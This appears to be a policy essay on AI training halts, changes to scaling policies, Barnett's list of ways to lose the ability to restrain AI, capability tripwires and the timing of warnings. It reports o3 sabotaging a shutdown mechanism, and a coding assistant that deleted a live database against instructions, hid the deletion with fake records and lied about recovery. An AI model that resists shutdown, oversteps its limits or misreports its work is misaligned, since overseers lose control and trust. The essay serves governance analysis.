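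The two training halts lasted 25 days at most. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models were gaining 15.5 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or about one point every 25 days. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, released three months apart, differed by 3.5 points. A company that lost only about one point would remain close to its rivals, especially if they had also slowed down. Anthropic's pause seems to have overlapped at least partly with OpenAI's, though the published dates are too vague to be sure.

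The new safeguards may slow AI development more than the halts did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs extra computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when they run. With a fixed number of chips, the company could do about 17% less of this work, equivalent to losing 61 days of it a year. The loss to research as a whole is smaller because the estimate doesn't cover all computing. OpenAI has also reserved computing for continuous attack tests and says its new requirements slow its releases.

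Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that safety mattered more than any company's momentum and that it was "a good time to slow down", in comments quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter. He deserves some credit for acting on this. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop, since it can face lawsuits and lose customers if its agents break into other companies' systems. It has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The halts are therefore weaker evidence that a company would stop when others would get most of the benefit.

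### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards the company had to have in place as its models became more dangerous. If capabilities got ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe.

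A revision in October 2024 widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had crossed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to stop whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and the AI policy publication Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

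Semafor reported that the reason was to avoid slowing development. A serious argument for this is that a company that stops alone may lose its position without reducing the overall risk, as in Tan's model of a race.

Even if every developer adopted the new rule, it would never require two of them to stop at the same time, because only one company can be well ahead at a time. In a close race, no company would have to stop. Each company would also have to judge its own lead without full information about its rivals' unreleased models.

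The old promise was also meant to make a company prepare its safeguards in time. Suppose safeguards cost $200m, and without them there is a 50% chance of a pause that costs $1bn. The company saves $300m on average by preparing. If having a close rival excuses the company from pausing, that incentive disappears, though it may still prepare for other reasons.

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models are approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So far the company has described extra safeguards, not weaker ones. Still, a company that can revise its rules just as they start to restrict it remains mostly free to continue training.

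Anthropic partially paused training in summer 2026, when it had already weakened its promise to pause, so a company can stop without a strong commitment. Without one, stopping depends on managers deciding each time that the danger justifies what the company would lose by stopping.

### Calls to slow down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He wrote that AI improving its own successors "is starting to happen across the industry". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed with the essay and pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

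ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position makes sense if the main danger comes from faults that each company can find and fix in its own models, but it is much less persuasive if competition leads companies to skip the checks that would reveal those faults.

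Anthropic filed its prospectus six weeks after the essay, and Mowshowitz read the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless rivals joined. This is consistent with the essay, since Amodei had offered to accept evaluators even if no other company did, but had not offered to slow down alone. The weakness of this position is that every company can wait for the others. An offer to slow down would be easier to test if it specified which companies had to join, what work they would stop, and what evidence Anthropic would accept that they had stopped.

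Governments could organise a slowdown, but the American government has said it doesn't want to. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and then promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. The barrier is political, because his administration showed in June that it could take Claude Fable 5 away from every customer within hours. Companies that arranged a slowdown among themselves might break competition law, so they may need the government's help even if they all agree.

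### Longer, joint and compulsory stops

A six-month halt would be much harder on a company than several short ones. Open-weight models are only about four to eight months behind, so by the end of the halt customers might be able to switch to comparable and much cheaper models. A company that stopped alone would therefore lose more with each month, even if it could afford to keep paying its suppliers.

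A company that stopped training until it could reliably align more capable models would also need to know when to restart. OpenAI's conditions in September were tasks that engineers could finish in days, but this company would have no comparably clear endpoint. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that even OpenAI's narrower plan, to keep training offline until safeguards "justify broader internet access", doesn't specify what those safeguards must achieve.

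A joint stop would require each company to check that the others had stopped, which the 2026 halts did not require. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced it only on 23 October. For 22 days, a rival that relied on OpenAI's public statements would have believed it was still paused. Under a joint agreement, a delay that long could give one side a secret lead and make the other reluctant to stop again. Evaluators inside each company could prevent such a delay if they were free to report a restart immediately.

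No government ordered any of the training halts in 2026. The June order against Fable 5 was compulsory, but it covered access to a finished model, and customers could see at once whether Anthropic had complied. Enforcing a halt to training would require officials to inspect activity that outsiders can't see. If the halt were long, they would also have to deal with the compute overhang created by chips that kept arriving.

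In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It compares the ideal version to the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, though it doubts that AI developers can yet be as rigorous. If the law made such documents a condition of training, a regulator could stop a run by rejecting them, without first proving that the model was dangerous.

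## Whether a point of no return can be recognised in advance

A regulator that can stop a training run without proof of danger must still decide when to use that power. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why such timing is difficult. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

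Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, rather than to try harder to forecast. A government would need to know which AI developments would leave it unable to correct a mistake in order to follow that advice, and Barnett has tried to list them.

### Fifteen ways to lose the ability to restrain AI

The restraint Barnett assumes is based on the agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they went only to these centres. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and let one another check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models.

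The plan is meant to stop anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model, meaning one that could directly cause a catastrophe, greatly help somebody develop a model that would, or be modified to do either. Barnett sorts the threats to the plan into four groups. The last column of the table shows what he thinks each pathway could directly cause.

| Group | Pathway | Reversibility | Could directly cause |
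|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments can't track existing chips | Difficult | A dangerous model |
| Hardware | Governments can't track new chip production | Difficult | A dangerous model |
| Hardware | Somebody defeats the monitoring of chips | Reversible | A dangerous model; refusal of inspections |
| Training limit | Developers learn to train across many small clusters | Difficult | A dangerous model |
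| Training limit | Training methods keep improving | Almost impossible | A dangerous model |
| Training limit | New kinds of AI need far less training, or models gain ability by running for longer | Almost impossible | A dangerous model |
| Training limit | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult | The three pathways above |
| Dangerous models | Somebody develops one | Almost impossible | Release of that model or of an autonomous one |
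| Dangerous models | Somebody publishes or steals one | Almost impossible | None listed |
| Dangerous models | One that can sustain itself gets loose | Almost impossible | None listed |
| Politics | Society depends on AI, or the public supports it | Difficult | None listed |
| Politics | AI companies gain political influence | Reversible | None listed |
| Politics | States refuse inspections | Reversible | A dangerous model; failed research restrictions |
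| Politics | Nobody deters or punishes violations | Reversible | Failed research restrictions |
| Politics | War, or power spread among more states | Difficult | A dangerous model |

Barnett rates each pathway separately, which makes some pathways look safer than they are. Seven of the ten he considers reversible or difficult to reverse could directly cause one he considers almost impossible to reverse. For example, a state that refuses inspections this year may accept them next year, but by then it may have trained a dangerous model.

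Eight of the other 14 pathways could lead states to refuse inspections or make an existing refusal worse. If chips are widely scattered, for example, inspectors have to visit more places, including some that governments would rather keep secret. If states stop trusting the devices that monitor chips, they may have to show their rivals everything the chips are doing. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the power is off, but they would lose the income from running existing models.

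Barnett acknowledges that he can't identify a clear point of no return on any of these pathways. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before a developer trains a system what it will be able to do. Nor can anyone reliably measure whether a system could start dangerous AI development by itself. Governments therefore don't know where the threshold lies, unlike a navigator who knows how much fuel the trip home requires.

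Barnett therefore recommends acting before the signs are clear. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated and fund research into chip monitoring. Companies would have to report their systems' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Governments could also station inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their main AI data centres are. He argues that these steps would cost relatively little and would not themselves halt AI development.

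### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he gives no test for separating "difficult" from "almost impossible". He rates scattered chips as difficult to bring back under control, but also writes that widespread scattering might be effectively irreversible. The "difficult" rating seems right only if governments control new production, so that nobody can replace the scattered chips as they wear out.

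A change can also be irreversible without being decisive. Every improvement in training methods is irreversible because nobody can unlearn it, but the plan fails only when somebody can train a dangerous model on unmonitored hardware. In Barnett's extreme example, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough, but his rating does not indicate how close that is.

Other kinds of restraint would produce different ratings. More efficient training would not stop a government from making AI developers pay for the damage they cause, or from barring hospitals from certain uses of AI. The American government did not need chip tracking to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June. Barnett accepts that his measures matter less to governments willing to accept weaker assurance. But liability and hospital rules would do little to stop a foreign or secret developer, the case that concerns him most.

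Barnett's plan also assumes that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. If a model with the cyber abilities that OpenAI feared in GPT-6 Astra meets his definition, governments would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

### Tripwires for dangerous capabilities

Governments and companies can prepare for incomplete evidence by agreeing in advance how much is enough to act on. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed doing this with "tripwire" capabilities. If a model had one, its developer would have to put particular safeguards in place, or delay training or release if it couldn't.

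Karnofsky suggested six AI capabilities that could serve as tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: guiding a non-expert through making and releasing one, and raising a modest state programme to the level of leading experts. Two concern cyberattacks: raising a modest state programme to the level of the best intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery of serious software flaws. The other two are making professional persuasion far more effective per dollar and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

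He chose capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and would be hard to guard against. Each also had to have some real chance of causing more than $100bn in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10bn. These criteria exclude many harms that people could correct after the first incidents. For example, AI that helped fraudsters might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences before the losses became enormous.

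Karnofsky pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. In a limit eval for biological weapons, an AI might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. He cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear bomb without classified information. A model that fails easier tests would presumably fail the limit eval too. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test could show that it is safe, so he thinks developers should assume it may well have the dangerous capability.

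Anthropic had built its safety policy on commitments of this kind, with mixed results. When it replaced the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that the commitments had pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse. But its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

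Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution despite its uncertainty. That uncertainty was a bigger problem outside the company, because Anthropic found it was a weak basis for asking other developers and governments to act.

Another reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such a declaration would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, argued for replacing the company's specific commitments with aspirational goals. An outside tester with no revenue at stake could remove the incentive to stay silent, but would face the same ambiguous results.

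### Watching for signs of lost control

Intelligence agencies have long used a warning method that doesn't depend on a single threshold. During the Cold War, analysts listed the steps an enemy would probably take before an attack, such as moving troops, and looked for evidence of them. Analysts call each step an indicator, and evidence that it is happening an indication. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

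Their seven indicators are deception, manipulating people, secretly pursuing unintended goals, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training, and gradually losing safe behaviour. They find evidence of all seven. In early trials by Palisade Research, for instance, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100.

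Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define six warning levels. At Level 0 nobody has seen any signs, and at Level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and attempts to restore it fail.

One of their cases shows how hard the scale is to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. It created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. As an isolated incident that people soon contained, this belongs at Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link the behaviour to three of their indicators, and their description of Level 4 includes concealment, measurable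 harm and the presence of three indicators in one case. The description doesn't specify whether all these conditions must hold. Officials could therefore cite the scale for or against acting. The report takes no position on the current level.

It does warn that by Level 4 such systems may already be in use on a large scale, and that AI may then act too quickly for people to contain it. The method also covers only the behaviour of AI systems, which could all behave perfectly while governments lost track of chips or a company prepared to publish a dangerous model's weights.

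### Why the alarm has to sound early

A warning is useful only if people can finish responding before the danger arrives. If the relevant ability doubles every d months and a response takes L months, the ability will grow by a factor of 2^(L/d) during the response. The response therefore has to begin at

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(L/d)

L is the time available to act, which includes confirming the warning, agreeing on a response, and passing and enforcing any laws. The table gives the trigger as a share of the dangerous level. If L is 12 months and the ability doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that period, so the trigger is one-eighth of the dangerous level.

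| Time needed to act | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| 12 months | 6% | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 24 months | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% | 25% |

If officials misjudge the doubling time, their estimate of the time available will be wrong by the same proportion. If they assume four months and the true figure is three, they have nine months instead of 12, and AI will be at twice the dangerous level when restrictions timed for month 12 take effect. If the true figure is six months, they have 18 months and could have waited another half-year.

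The uncertainty is much greater for limits on training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A government that needs a year to tighten its limit would have to set it at a third of the dangerous amount at the slower rate, or a sixtieth at the faster rate. If it prepared for the slower rate and the faster one was correct, it would have a little over three months to tighten the limit.

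Officials may also be wrong about the level at which AI becomes dangerous. If that level is a tenth of what they expected, a trigger set at an eighth of the expected level will give no warning.

The formula also requires an ability measurable on a scale. It isn't clear what an eighth of the ability to guide an amateur through making a weapon would be. The length of tasks AI can complete is easier to use. If the danger begins when AI can do a month-long research project alone (about 160 hours of work), the trigger in the 12-month example would be a 20-hour task.

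A government can reduce the harm from all these errors by responding faster. If it has already passed the necessary law, located the chips and trained inspectors, it might need four months to respond instead of 12. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger would rise from an eighth of the dangerous level to half. This is the best argument for Barnett's recommendations, because governments that prepare can wait longer for evidence before they restrict anything.

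### Restraint can also be hard to undo

Restrictions can last long after the reasons for them have weakened. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, and the ban was still in force in 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. A halt to AI development could persist in the same way. Officials would have jobs enforcing it, companies with approved models would be glad to have no new competitors, and a state that resumed training might alarm its treaty partners into racing again. The skilled teams needed to resume development would also have broken up.

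Suppose a government receives a warning that has a 10% chance of being correct, and ignoring a correct warning would cause a loss of 500. A halt would prevent the loss but cost 20 a year in delayed benefits. A one-year halt is worthwhile because it costs 20 and avoids an expected loss of 50. If nobody manages to lift the halt for five years, it costs 100, and the government would have done better to ignore the warning.

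Early triggers are also likely to cause more false alarms. If one new model in 20 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, it would flag nine dangerous models and 19 safe ones out of 200, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. After a few false alarms, ministers might ignore the next warning. A correct warning can also damage credibility. If the response works, no disaster follows, and the public may conclude that there was never any danger.

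Some restraints have ended easily. In 1974, biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They replaced the halt with safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year, and regulators later relaxed those rules. The order against Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI ended its September halt within 11 days. But these restraints were narrow, and the people under them were eager to resume. A treaty covering the world's chips would have far more supporters with a reason to keep it.

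A ban could expire automatically unless legislators renewed it, although rivals might then stockpile chips and wait for it to lapse. A later government can repeal a ban even if it has no expiry date, but no government can recall a dangerous model from everyone who has copied it. This difference is a good reason to accept some false alarms before an irreversible step such as publishing weights. It is a weaker reason to stop all frontier training, because the deaths of people waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to discover are also irreversible.

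### Whether there will be time to correct mistakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much more time than Barnett does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from it. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, which also took decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so regulators would have time to find problems and correct them.

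Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than keep powerful AI in a few hands. If only a few companies control it, a failure at one of them can affect everybody. This is a strong objection to Barnett's proposal to steer small customers towards large cloud companies.

Gallup found that only 12% of American employees used AI every day at the end of 2025, which fits the view that adoption is slow. But some dangers don't depend on adoption. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in didn't require other organisations to adopt them. A model could automate AI research inside the company that built it, and a thief who stole its weights wouldn't wait for regulators' approval to use it. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason for patience about dependence on AI at work, but not about stolen weights or automated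 research.

Governments can begin to prepare before they settle this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, both of which would be useful whether AI spread slowly or became dangerous before it spread.

Jedlička raises a different problem with predicting a point of no return, which is that people react to predictions. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. He thinks predictions about AI could have the opposite effect, because fear of a technological singularity, a sudden leap in AI, could provoke enough opposition to prevent it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. He also expects events to unfold differently in the United States, China and the European Union, so there may be no single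 date for the whole world.

If Jedlička is right, public alarm could sharply reduce the time a government needs to act. But he concedes that such upheavals are hard to foresee, even for the people who take part in them. A government that suppressed one might become stronger. He also warns against assuming that society will correct itself this time because it has usually done so before. The possibility of a backlash is therefore a poor reason to delay preparations. Voters could demand a halt to AI development within weeks, but their government could not enforce it without knowing where the chips were.
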